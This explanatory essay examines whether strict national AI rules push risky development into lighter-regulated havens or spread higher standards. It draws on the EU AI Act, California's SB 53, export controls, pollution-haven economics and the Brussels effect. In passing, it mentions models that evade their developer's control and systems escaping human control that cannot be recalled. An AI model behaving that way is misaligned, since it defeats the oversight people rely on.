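# Do strict national AI rules drive risky development abroad or raise standards everywhere?

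## How national rules reach AI systems, and how developers can respond

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) one territory at a time, but the companies that build AI systems mostly sell them in many territories and can often choose where to build them. A strict rule in one country may therefore lead a company to change its practices everywhere, or only to move the regulated work elsewhere. Moving the work is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how to carry out an activity so that lighter rules apply. A place whose lighter rules attract the activity is a haven, whether or not its government wants it to be. The question is whether strict national AI rules do more to drive risky development into havens or to raise standards in countries that never passed them.

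Suppose an American company plans to release a general-purpose model, which customers can adapt to many tasks, worldwide next month, but has just discovered that it kept poor records of its training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of such models to document them, inform the businesses that build on them and deal with copyright, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The company could reconstruct the records and sell one properly documented model everywhere. It could also train a second model for Europe, leave Europe out, or release the model there anyway and risk enforcement. Moving its offices wouldn't help, because the Act applies to anyone who sells in Europe. If the rule had instead governed training in the United States, moving would have been one of the first options to consider.

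### Location rules and market-access rules

A location rule applies to AI systems that somebody builds, trains or runs in a territory, while a market-access rule applies to systems that somebody sells or uses there, wherever they came from. Statutes rarely use either term, so readers have to check the clause on scope to tell which kind of rule a statute contains.

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is mostly a market-access rule. It covers providers who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems in their work, which the Act calls deployers. It applies to providers and deployers elsewhere when somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score from a firm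 in Lagos or Nairobi. The firm may have to ask whether the Act applies to it even if it runs its system entirely outside Europe. Okoro and Radeljić note that what counts as "use" in the EU is still open to interpretation.

Article 2's exclusions may matter more for risky development. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under the Act, a laboratory in Paris is therefore as free to train and experiment as one in Texas, so developers gain nothing under it by moving a training run out of Europe. However, the Act also gives European regulators little power over dangers that arise before release.

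California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies because of what they have trained. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. None of these definitions mentions California or any other place. The duties also extend to models a company has not released, since developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. On the face of the text, a developer can't escape the law by training in Nevada or turning away Californian customers, though it is unclear how far the state could enforce it against a company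 with no tie to California.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, repeats most of those definitions and adds a territorial limit. The text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Either developing a model there (a location trigger) or deploying it there (a market-access trigger) is enough. The law therefore covers a company that trains in Virginia and serves customers in Manhattan, as well as one that trains in Buffalo and sells only abroad. California's law has no such clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York's clause could help its law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far a US state may burden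 trade with other states.

Copyright law on training, at least in the United Kingdom, comes closest to a rule that depends only on where the training happens. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also argued, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that importing the model into the UK was unlawful because making it there would have infringed copyright. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the judge accepted that a download can count as an import but held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it had never stored the pictures. Getty has permission to appeal. A win would bring the law much closer to a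 rule about which models may enter the country, even if they were trained elsewhere.

Some rules about training apply regardless of where the training happens. Another California law, which CalMatters summarises, requires developers to publish documentation about their training data when they make a generative AI system available to Californians. A developer that moves its training run to another continent must still publish the documentation, because the requirement depends on who can use the system.

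Export controls apply to particular items and sometimes to particular customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the US rules. Its *Part 734* covers items in the United States and items of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers certain foreign products that depend on US technology, and foreign goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share, usually 25 percent but 10 percent for a few destinations. Most published information and software is not covered. Moving abroad can free a company from an ordinary location rule, but US-made chips remain subject to these controls outside the country.

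For advanced chips, the buyer's identity also matters. In guidance of May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence when the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the customer is a subsidiary in a third country. Such companies could avoid this requirement by renting somebody else's chips in a third country, but a further rule has applied to these rentals since 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to these companies.

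### Five responses

A developer whose system fails a rule has roughly five options, and they have quite different effects on which AI systems exist in the world.

1. Comply everywhere. The developer changes its one product and sells the changed product in every market. The version that failed the rule disappears, including from countries that have no such rule.
2. Make a local version. The strict market gets a compliant system and the other markets keep the original. The world now has one more system, and just as many failing ones as before.
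3. Withhold. The developer delays the product in the strict market or never releases it there. The set of systems stays the same, and fewer people can use one of them.
4. Relocate. The developer moves training, staff or servers to a place with lighter rules. The system still comes into being, perhaps later or at greater cost, and the strict country loses its authority over the work.
5. Evade. The developer breaks the rule and conceals it, say by understating the size of a training run. The failing system stays in use in the strict market too, and the regulator believes otherwise.

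Relocating to another country is a lawful way to respond to strict rules, unlike evading them. A firm that moves its paperwork abroad but leaves its engineers in place falls somewhere between relocation and evasion.

Which of these responses work depends on what triggers the rule. Relocating doesn't help a developer avoid a rule based purely on market access if it keeps selling in the territory. If the rule depends only on where the work happens, withholding the product or offering a local version doesn't help, because the duty applies regardless of who the customers are. To avoid New York's law, a developer must both move its work out of the state and refuse customers there. Cost then strongly influences the choice among the remaining options. So part of the disagreement about whether strict rules drive developers abroad is about how the rules are drafted. People could correctly reach opposite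 conclusions depending on whether they have the EU's Act or British copyright law in mind.

A developer may also have an option in principle that it cannot use in practice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. It had no feasible way to block only foreign nationals at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and on 30 June it ended the directive, according to Digital Policy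 Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

For two weeks, all users lost access to the product because of a rule that covered only some of them. A developer can restrict a product to certain users only if it can tell them apart, and Anthropic couldn't do that in an evening. The order was also an unusual use of export law. Mayer Brown notes that the department had consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology or source code isn't transferred. A developer planning around the published rules would have had little reason to prepare for such an order.

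### The jurisdictional filter

One can think of a country's rules as a jurisdictional filter that some AI systems pass and others fail. If people obey the rules, the filter always looks like a success from inside the country, because the failing systems are gone. Its effect on the world depends on whether developers changed those systems, abandoned them, or carried on with them elsewhere.

Suppose four developers each sell an AI system both in a strict country and abroad, and all four systems fail the country's new rule. One developer fixes its system and sells the fixed version worldwide. Another discontinues its system. The other two withdraw theirs from the strict country but keep selling them abroad. The number of failing systems on sale falls from four to zero in the strict country and from four to two worldwide. If all four developers had withdrawn their systems only from the strict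 country, the number there would still have fallen to zero, but the worldwide number would have stayed at four.

In this example, though, the rule didn't move any activity abroad. The two withheld systems were already on sale there, and the rule added no others. A rule makes matters worse elsewhere only if it pushes activity there that would not otherwise have happened there, such as a training run that the developer had planned to do at home. A developer that withholds a product usually hasn't moved its work abroad.

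How much the surviving systems matter depends on the harm. An unfair credit score mainly hurts the person it describes, so a country that filters out a bad scoring system protects its own residents even if the system stays in use elsewhere. SB 53 addresses dangers that can cross borders: expert help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. A filter in one country does little against these unless it leads the developer to change or abandon the model. A filter also affects only the systems subject to it, and Article 2 excludes most of what happens before release.

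### Pollution havens: effect, hypothesis and dumping

Economists have argued about the same worry in manufacturing since the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement was about to make firms in the United States and Canada, where environmental rules were strict, compete directly with firms in Mexico, where they were lax. Critics predicted an environmental disaster for Mexico and a jobs disaster for its partners. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) separates three ideas that are easily confused in such arguments.

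A pollution haven effect occurs when a country tightens its environmental rules and, other things equal, exports fewer dirty goods or imports more of them as a result. Most conventional economic models predict this effect because tighter rules typically raise production costs.

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that when trade barriers fall, pollution-intensive production shifts from countries with strict environmental rules to countries with lax ones. Copeland and Taylor derived it in 1994 from a model of two countries that differ only in the skills of their people. The more skilled country is richer, and because people want a cleaner environment as their incomes rise, it chooses stricter rules. Once the two trade freely, dirty production moves to the poorer country. Pollution falls in the rich country but rises in the poor one, and the world total rises because the dirtiest industries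 now operate under the weaker standards.

The hypothesis requires a strong effect, but the effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false. In the 1994 model, differences in regulation are the only reason to trade. When Copeland and Taylor added other reasons, the model still produced the effect, but the hypothesis no longer always held. Suppose the strict country has cheap electricity and experienced steelworkers. If it tightens its rules, it loses some orders but still exports steel. A rule on AI training could similarly send a few training runs abroad while most of the industry stays for the country's chips, power and engineers. Those few departures would be evidence for the effect but very little evidence about the hypothesis. Taylor also argues that finding only a small effect would count against the hypothesis, since other advantages must then outweigh regulation.

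Environmental dumping occurs when a government sets laxer pollution rules than it would if it had no strategic rivalry with other governments, so that countries acting separately end up with more pollution than they would have agreed on together. This is close to what people usually mean by a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules, or decline to tighten them, to attract or keep business. Dumping can produce the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, but the pattern can also arise without it. In the 1994 model, each government weighs income against the damage to its own residents. No government undercuts another, yet dirty industry still moves to the poorer country, and trade leaves people better off. Finding risky AI work in a country with light rules would therefore not show that its government had kept them light to attract the work, because its parliament may not yet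 have addressed the subject.

All of this concerns pollution from production. For pollution from consumption, such as car exhaust, Taylor reports in a footnote that the result reverses, and strict regulation gives a country an advantage in dirty goods. This is probably because its residents buy fewer of them, which leaves its producers with more to sell abroad. A market-access rule for AI resembles a rule on consumption because it restricts what people in the territory can buy and use. The part of Article 2 that deals with providers does not cover a European company that builds a system at home and sells it only outside the EU, so a rule of this kind gives such a company no reason to leave.

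## The view that strict rules push risky development elsewhere

A rule on work done inside a country gives companies a reason to leave, and on this view many will. The strict country loses the investment, while the risky work continues abroad under weaker rules. Other governments may then loosen their rules to attract companies. Most of this reasoning comes from the economics of pollution.

### How trade can raise total pollution

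The pollution haven hypothesis comes from a two-country model in *North-South Trade and the Environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 1994). In the model, a rich North and a poor South can each make goods ranging from very clean to very dirty. Firms can reduce their pollution only by diverting resources from production. Both governments tax pollution, and the North sets the higher tax.

Taylor breaks the reasoning into steps. A country's characteristics, such as its technology and its workers' skills, determine its income, and its income determines how strictly it regulates. Strict rules raise production costs, most of all in the dirtiest industries, and costs determine which goods each country exports and where firms invest. Trade and investment then change how much each country pollutes and earns, and governments adjust their rules in response until the process settles. Strict rules push dirty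 industry abroad only if every step holds. If rules add little to costs, or if costs have little influence on where firms produce, dirty industry stays where it is.

An invented example shows why total world pollution rises. Suppose the North and the South each make 100 tonnes of steel before trade opens. Northern mills release 1 unit of pollution per tonne and Southern mills release 3, so the total is 400 units. Once trade opens, the South makes all 200 tonnes and the North makes something cleaner. The North's steel pollution falls to zero, but the South's rises from 300 units to 600. The world makes the same amount of steel with 50% more pollution.

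Trade has two other effects in the full model. Both countries produce more, which adds pollution, but they also grow richer and tighten their rules, which reduces it. Taylor explains that these effects largely cancel out because of the way Copeland and Taylor built the model. The move of dirty industry to the South therefore determines the result.

The result can reverse if the countries differ in other ways. In *A Simple Model of Trade, Capital Mobility, and the Environment*, Copeland and Taylor (1997) gave the North more capital as well as more income, and found that free trade then lowers world pollution. Industries such as steel and chemicals need a lot of capital, which can keep them in the North despite its stricter rules. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of capital, so the 1997 model may be the better guide to AI.

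In the 1994 model, pollution harms only the country that produces it, so the North at least gets cleaner air when its mills close. Copeland and Taylor later modeled pollution that crosses borders, and according to Taylor, the dirty industries still moved and total pollution still rose. This second case is more worrying for AI, because if a developer leaves a strict country and then trains a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, the strict country has lost the developer and is still exposed to the weapon.

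### One company's decision

A company's decision to move depends on whether moving costs less than staying. In an example with illustrative figures, a developer faces a location rule on training that costs $10 million a year to comply with. The developer plans five years ahead, so staying costs $50 million. Moving its staff and computers abroad would cost $60 million, so it stays.

Now suppose that a regulator must also approve the developer's next model before training starts, and that the wait costs $40 million in sales lost to faster rivals. Staying now costs $90 million, so the developer moves. It would have moved for any delay that cost more than $10 million. If the developer discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, five years of compliance cost about $38 million in today's money, and the delay would have to cost more than $22 million to make the developer move.

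Baidu waited roughly six months for Chinese regulators to finish a security assessment of its chatbot ERNIE Bot, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. A government worried about losing developers may therefore gain more by speeding up its decisions than by loosening its requirements.

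The $60 million applies only to a company that already has operations to move. A startup choosing its first office might pay an extra $5 million to set up abroad but $50 million to comply at home, so it would go abroad even without a delay. It would not appear on any list of departing companies. A country could therefore lose much of its future AI industry even if every existing developer stayed.

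Moving may also become cheaper. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that companies will have more choice about where to locate as AI agents take over their work, because moving software between data centres is easier than moving employees between countries. If agents cut the cost of moving from $60 million to $40 million, the developer in the example would leave over compliance costs alone.

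Inference Magazine's main precedent is Delaware, where many American companies have their legal home. After a ruling let companies leave with the approval of a simple majority of shareholders instead of all of them, Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated in Texas. But a company can change its legal home without moving its laboratories. The magazine accepts that managers, shareholders and specialised equipment still tie companies to places. It also expects cheap electricity and plentiful computing power to attract companies, along with light regulation, so a country with strict rules could still compete on electricity and computing power.

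### A race between two governments

Taylor explains that governments in the 1994 model have no reason to race each other, because pollution stays local and each government assumes its own rules won't affect world prices. A race can begin when two governments want the same companies. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with country A's first in each pair.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
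| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax, because lax rules attract B's developers. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax but 0 by being strict, because it loses its developers and remains exposed to whatever they build. Country A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both choose lax rules and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

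This can happen even if neither government is reckless or corrupt. It can also happen if developers are unwilling to move, because a threat to leave can weaken a rule as long as ministers believe it.

The outcome depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for a lax country facing a strict one. If few developers would move and that payoff is only 2, a government that expects its rival to stay strict does better by staying strict too, and both can keep getting 3. A government that expects its rival to be lax still chooses lax rules, so each needs some assurance that the other will stay strict. They also make these choices year after year, so each can respond if the other loosens its rules. Evidence from actual legislation is needed to establish whether governments have cut standards to attract business.

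### When competition leads to good rules

Competition for investment need not push standards below the efficient level. Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modeled local governments that try to attract investment in order to raise wages. Each government sets a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for the local environment. If a community's residents are all alike as workers, majority voting leads it to set the tax at zero and choose the efficient standard, at which a slightly cleaner environment would cost exactly what residents are willing to pay for it.

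This works because investors can earn the same return elsewhere, so residents both pay for a stricter standard, through lower wages, and enjoy its benefit. Suppose a factory would raise a town's wages by $5 million but do $6 million of harm to its residents. The voters turn it away, and they are right to, even if the next town is eager to have it.

This result fails when towns tax capital. If the same factory would also pay the town $2 million in tax, the voters gain $7 million against $6 million of harm and let it in. The country as a whole gains nothing from the tax, because another town would otherwise have collected it. Oates and Schwab also find distortions in communities where residents' interests differ. For instance, a majority living on wages might welcome a factory whose smoke also reaches retired neighbours who earn nothing from it.

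Harm that crosses borders causes a similar problem. If half of the $6 million of harm fell on the next town, the voters would count only $3 million and accept the factory even without the tax. The result also depends on having many communities and investors, none large enough to bargain. A company with the only big project on offer can ask each town to beat the last one's terms.

Frontier AI does not fit these conditions well. Governments tax AI companies' profits and their employees' pay, the worst harms could spread anywhere, and only a few companies train the most capable models. Oates and Schwab's result is more reassuring for harms that stay local, such as those from an unfair hiring tool.

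Workers who can move may also slow the race. Taylor describes a model by Elbers and Withagen in which lax rules attract skilled workers with higher pay but repel them with dirtier air. Some governments in the model avoid lax rules because skilled workers would leave. The threat of workers leaving gives little protection against a danger that reaches everyone, because an engineer is just as exposed in the strict country as in the haven.

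### Who makes this argument about AI

AI companies make the argument most directly when they oppose particular rules. In 2025 the British government was considering whether to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) warns that "complex, expensive compliance requirements will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere". OpenAI expected researchers to follow the training. As in the calculation above, it pointed to both a cost and a delay, because lawyers would have to check before each new training run whether more owners had opted out.

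OpenAI wanted a broad exception that would let developers train on lawfully obtained works with no opt-out, so it had a clear interest in making the alternative look damaging. It also opposed applying British copyright law to models trained abroad, a rule that would have removed much of the benefit of moving training elsewhere. The company said that energy costs and planning rules for data centres, as well as copyright, affect where developers train.

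According to Onward's *Permission to Learn*, Britain's legal uncertainty already leads developers to train in places such as the United States, Japan and Singapore. Onward is a British think tank that campaigns for looser copyright rules. Expensive electricity in Britain could also be part of the reason developers train abroad.

OpenAI has made different predictions to different audiences. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, and predicted that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. In August 2025, its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to avoid duplicating federal and international safety frameworks. OpenAI (2025) wrote that California "is most effective when it sets the path for other states and countries", which is close to the opposite view, that strict rules spread. The company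 may have believed both statements, but each supported what it was asking for at the time.

In a submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" to argue that China gains from American state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI was asking the federal government to exempt companies from state rules on frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal scheme. In its account, regulated companies lose ground to rivals already abroad, which in Taylor's chain is a change in trade and needs no change in where anyone invests. Abiri presents this as a warning that development will move to lightly regulated places, but OpenAI's argument doesn't involve companies relocating.

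European industry cites surveys to support this view. Tanuja Randery of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) told Reuters that nearly four in ten European startups, and more than half of the fastest-growing ones, would consider leaving the region to grow (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*). She also said businesses report spending as much as 40 cents of every euro on regulatory compliance instead of technology. The startup figures come from a survey by AWS, which sells cloud services to such businesses.

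Startups that consider moving may never do so, and Randery said they were reconsidering their location because they couldn't get enough funding and support. In a British survey that Abiri cites, 43 percent of founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. That makes it hard to blame the Act for most of the interest in leaving Europe. A startup that left the EU but kept selling there would still have to comply with the Act.

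People without products to sell make broader claims. In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023), an academic and former intelligence analyst, compares AI with offshore finance. Nussbaum's example is a hypothetical firm that wants to generate false stories to swing an election in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law and rents a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Investigators would need help from several governments to piece the operation together.

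Nussbaum also points to shipping. Owners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules, even though ships are huge and easy to track. Software should be harder to control. The comparison seems most convincing for small models that many people can run. Nussbaum accepts that the most effective systems in 2023 were large, expensive and owned by big firms with much to lose from irresponsible behaviour, but expects models to shrink and spread. Researchers of illicit finance may be quick to see the same pattern in AI, but Nussbaum has no obvious commercial stake in the answer.

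United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a 2026 article by Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move to countries with fewer restrictions. Avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage. Marwala names no developer that has moved for this reason. The article recommends that countries agree on common standards through the UN and similar bodies, which would give the UN, the university's parent organisation, a larger role. OpenAI describes much the same danger but concludes that governments should ask less of developers.

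### The objection that deregulation defeats itself

Governments often conclude from this view that they should loosen rules at home to avoid losing a race abroad. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes this policy, calling it the Regulation Sacrifice and arguing that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold. The country's lead must last, rules must slow developers enough to matter, and the safety gained by being first must outweigh the danger of hasty deployment.

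On the first assumption, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, but techniques spread through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs.

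Abiri's evidence that good rules needn't slow companies is weaker. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40 percent. Both figures compare faster regulation with slower regulation, but a developer choosing between a strict country and a haven wants to know how much even fast regulation would slow it down compared with no regulation. Abiri does accept that badly designed rules can be very expensive.

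On security, Abiri argues that a country racing without safeguards soon loses control of what it builds. Rivals can steal or copy a model and strip out its protections, so the country gets a few months' lead before its adversaries have the same dangerous capabilities. If the system escapes human control, there may be no way to recall it.

In the game between two governments, Abiri disputes the payoff of 4 for undercutting a strict rival. If lax rules bring only a brief lead and new dangers, a country gains little by undercutting, and both can stay strict. People who hold the relocation view can reply that a government whose rival is already lax still gets 0 by being strict and 1 by being lax too. "Mutually assured deregulation" is a fair name for the outcome in which both get 1. Both governments can see that this outcome is bad, but neither can escape it alone. Abiri also calls for international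 coordination, so the two sides are closer on the remedy than the title suggests.

The evidence that AI spreads quickly can also support the relocation view. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, a country that forbids a dangerous kind of training may delay it by only months before somebody does it elsewhere. Abiri uses the short lead to show that deregulation gains little, but a short lead also limits what one country's ban can achieve.

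Some advocates of fast AI development want democracies to build the most powerful systems first. They argue that even a brief lead could be decisive, because they fear that early leaders will pull further ahead as AI helps to improve itself. Abiri answers that a leader without safeguards would soon lose its models to rivals anyway. The Chatbot Arena scores can't settle whether a brief lead would be decisive, because they show how fast rivals caught up while people still did most of the research.

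Advocates of speed also argue that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced systems. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to current models and still struggle to correct the models' failures, so they lack understanding rather than access. This is a fair answer to a company that wants fewer rules so that it can study its own models. It is less helpful to a government whose developers have left, because its inspectors can no longer visit their laboratories.

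## The view that strict rules in large markets raise standards everywhere

A company can move to escape rules that apply only where it operates, but to escape rules on what is sold in a market, it has to give up its customers there. On this view, few companies will give up a large, rich market, so they change their products to meet its rules. Many then sell the changed product everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, which raises standards even in countries whose governments took no action.

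### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up*, a 1995 book on trade and regulation. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes it as the opposite of the "Delaware effect", in which American states loosened their company law to attract incorporations. Exporters that have redesigned their products for the strict market have two reasons to ask their own government for the same standard. They could make more of a single product, and rivals that sell only at home would have to pay for the redesign too.

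Car exhaust is the standard example. Equitable Growth (2016) traces how California's early smog rules became a model for the national effort that led to the Environmental Protection Agency. US limits also helped raise European standards. In the 1980s, acid rain worried the German public, and German carmakers, which exported heavily to the United States, already built cars that could meet the stricter US limits. Germany successfully pressed for tighter limits across the European Community, according to Perkins and Neumayer (2010) in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* The tighter limits gave German firms an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while.

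Perkins and Neumayer also found the pattern in a large sample of developing countries. Those that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict exhaust limits tended to have stricter limits themselves, as did those with more foreign investment in their car industries. Earlier studies had found mixed results, perhaps because most counted trade in all goods with all countries. Their result is only a correlation, and a government that hopes to build an export industry might tighten its limits first and gain the exports later.

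The effect seems much weaker for rules that don't apply to products. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied what American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found at best a minor role for California. This needn't contradict the evidence about cars. A Michigan carmaker has to meet California's exhaust limits to sell cars there, but its Michigan factory doesn't have to meet California's limits on factory pollution.

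German carmakers gained on their rivals, but in the 1990s the economist Michael Porter made the bolder claim that regulation can benefit a whole industry. According to the Porter hypothesis, well-designed environmental rules push firms to innovate, and the innovations can save them more than they spend on compliance. Economists have found more support for the claim about innovation than for the claim about savings, and the evidence that regulation makes firms more competitive on balance is weak. It is hard to know which technologies would have appeared without the rules. The California effect doesn't depend on the Porter hypothesis, because a company can follow a strict rule worldwide and still earn less than it would have without the rule.

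### Bradford's five conditions

The law professor Anu Bradford applied the argument to the EU and named the result the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argues that the EU could spread its rules without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. The spread is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide and de jure when other governments copy them. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions that must all hold for the effect to occur.

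Strict rules can raise standards abroad only if the market is large enough that companies would lose more by leaving it than by complying. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market. But each company's decision depends on its own share of sales there. An EU directive on recycling old vehicles had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers adjusted. EU AI rules could likewise have little effect on a developer with few European customers.

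The government needs **regulatory capacity**, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) think the EU has both for AI. It has hired specialists and can draw on decades of product safety law. A provider that breaks the AI Act can face fines or lose access to the market.

The EU's rules can raise standards elsewhere only if they are stricter than the rules already there. Early in 2024, Almada and Radu judged the EU stricter than other jurisdictions on the most capable general-purpose models, some banned uses and the safety of high-risk systems, but they noted that China had stricter rules for online recommendations. California's SB 53 now imposes duties on developers for models they haven't released, so the strictest rule on unreleased models may be American. A large market can also spread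 lax rules. Vogel and Kagan report the political scientist Miles Kahler's warning that rich countries sometimes prefer light regulation, as the United States may in finance and telecommunications, and export that instead.

One condition for strict rules to raise standards elsewhere is that the people or activities they target can't easily move. A high tax on financial trades would send trading to another city, but European consumers won't move abroad to get better AI products. Most of the AI Act meets this condition because it governs access to the European market, wherever a system was developed. A rule that covered only training done in Europe would not, because companies could train their models elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might withdraw from Europe over the Act, but he dropped the threat within the week.

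**Non-divisibility** requires that a company find it impossible or unprofitable to follow different standards in different places. Sometimes the law makes it impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the two American companies couldn't merge in America alone, although regulators there had cleared the deal. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google struggled to separate its European data from the rest. Often the obstacle is only cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods. Bradford (2021) adds in *The European Union in a globalised world* that reputation can also be an obstacle, since some firms don't want to tell other customers that Europeans get better protection.

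This last condition often fails. Film companies gave DVDs region codes so they could vary releases by territory, and employers follow different labour laws in different countries without much trouble. Bradford even lists car exhaust technology as something manufacturers vary by region, which is a problem for the theory because it began with car exhaust.

Divisibility can also change. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in one evening. This obstacle was technical, and a company with a year's notice might well overcome it. Bradford accepts that such obstacles give companies a reason to invent ways around them.

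### One company's choice

Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from an AI product in a strict market and $80 million elsewhere. Regulators in the strict market then adopt a rule that the product does not meet.

Making a compliant version costs $5 million. Selling that version in the rest of the world costs another $2 million, because it costs slightly more to run and a few customers preferred the old one. Keeping both versions would avoid that loss but cost $6 million in duplicated engineering and testing. The company therefore complies everywhere, which earns it $93 million (100 − 5 − 2), compared with $89 million if it keeps two versions (100 − 5 − 6) and $80 million if it withholds the product from the strict market.

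Now suppose customers elsewhere dislike the compliant version, so selling it to them costs the company $15 million. The company then does best by making two versions. If the cost of compliance also rises from $5 million to $18 million, it does best by withholding the product from the strict market.

| Earnings, $ million | Comply everywhere | Two versions | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 93 | 89 | 80 |
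| Selling the compliant version elsewhere costs 15 | 80 | 89 | 80 |
| Compliance also costs 18 | 67 | 76 | 80 |

In general, a company prefers to sell one compliant product everywhere if selling it outside the strict market costs less than maintaining two versions. It stays in the strict market if its revenue there exceeds the cost of compliance plus the lower of those two costs.

The cost of making a compliant version affects whether a company stays in the regulated market, but not whether it sells one version or two, because a company that stays pays that cost either way. An expensive rule can therefore spread worldwide if its costs are mostly one-off and foreign customers don't mind the compliant version, while a cheap rule may stay local if they dislike the result. If foreign customers prefer the compliant version, perhaps because they take it as a sign of quality, the company has no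 reason to keep the old one.

The size of the market elsewhere matters too. If sales there triple to $240 million, the cost of selling the compliant version there also triples, from $2 million to $6 million. That equals the cost of keeping two versions, so any further growth abroad would make two versions cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect the Brussels effect to weaken as the market outside the EU grows. A fast-growing AI market elsewhere could therefore reduce Europe's influence even if Europe's own market doesn't shrink.

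### Which AI rules are hard to confine

Siegmann and Anderljung ask how early in production a company would have to split its product into two versions, which they call forking. Forking early means duplicating most of the work, but it can be trivial late in production. For example, when European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to remove some Autopilot functions there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

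If a model needs more representative training data to be legal in Europe, a developer that wants to keep its old model elsewhere has to train a second one. A rule that requires a record of where the data came from doesn't make the model worse for foreign customers, so a developer that has written the record for Europe can easily publish it everywhere. By contrast, a rule that forced developers to discard useful data could make the model worse for everybody. Training a separate model for Europe would then be expensive, and selling the worse model everywhere would be unpopular, so the developer might withhold its model from Europe.

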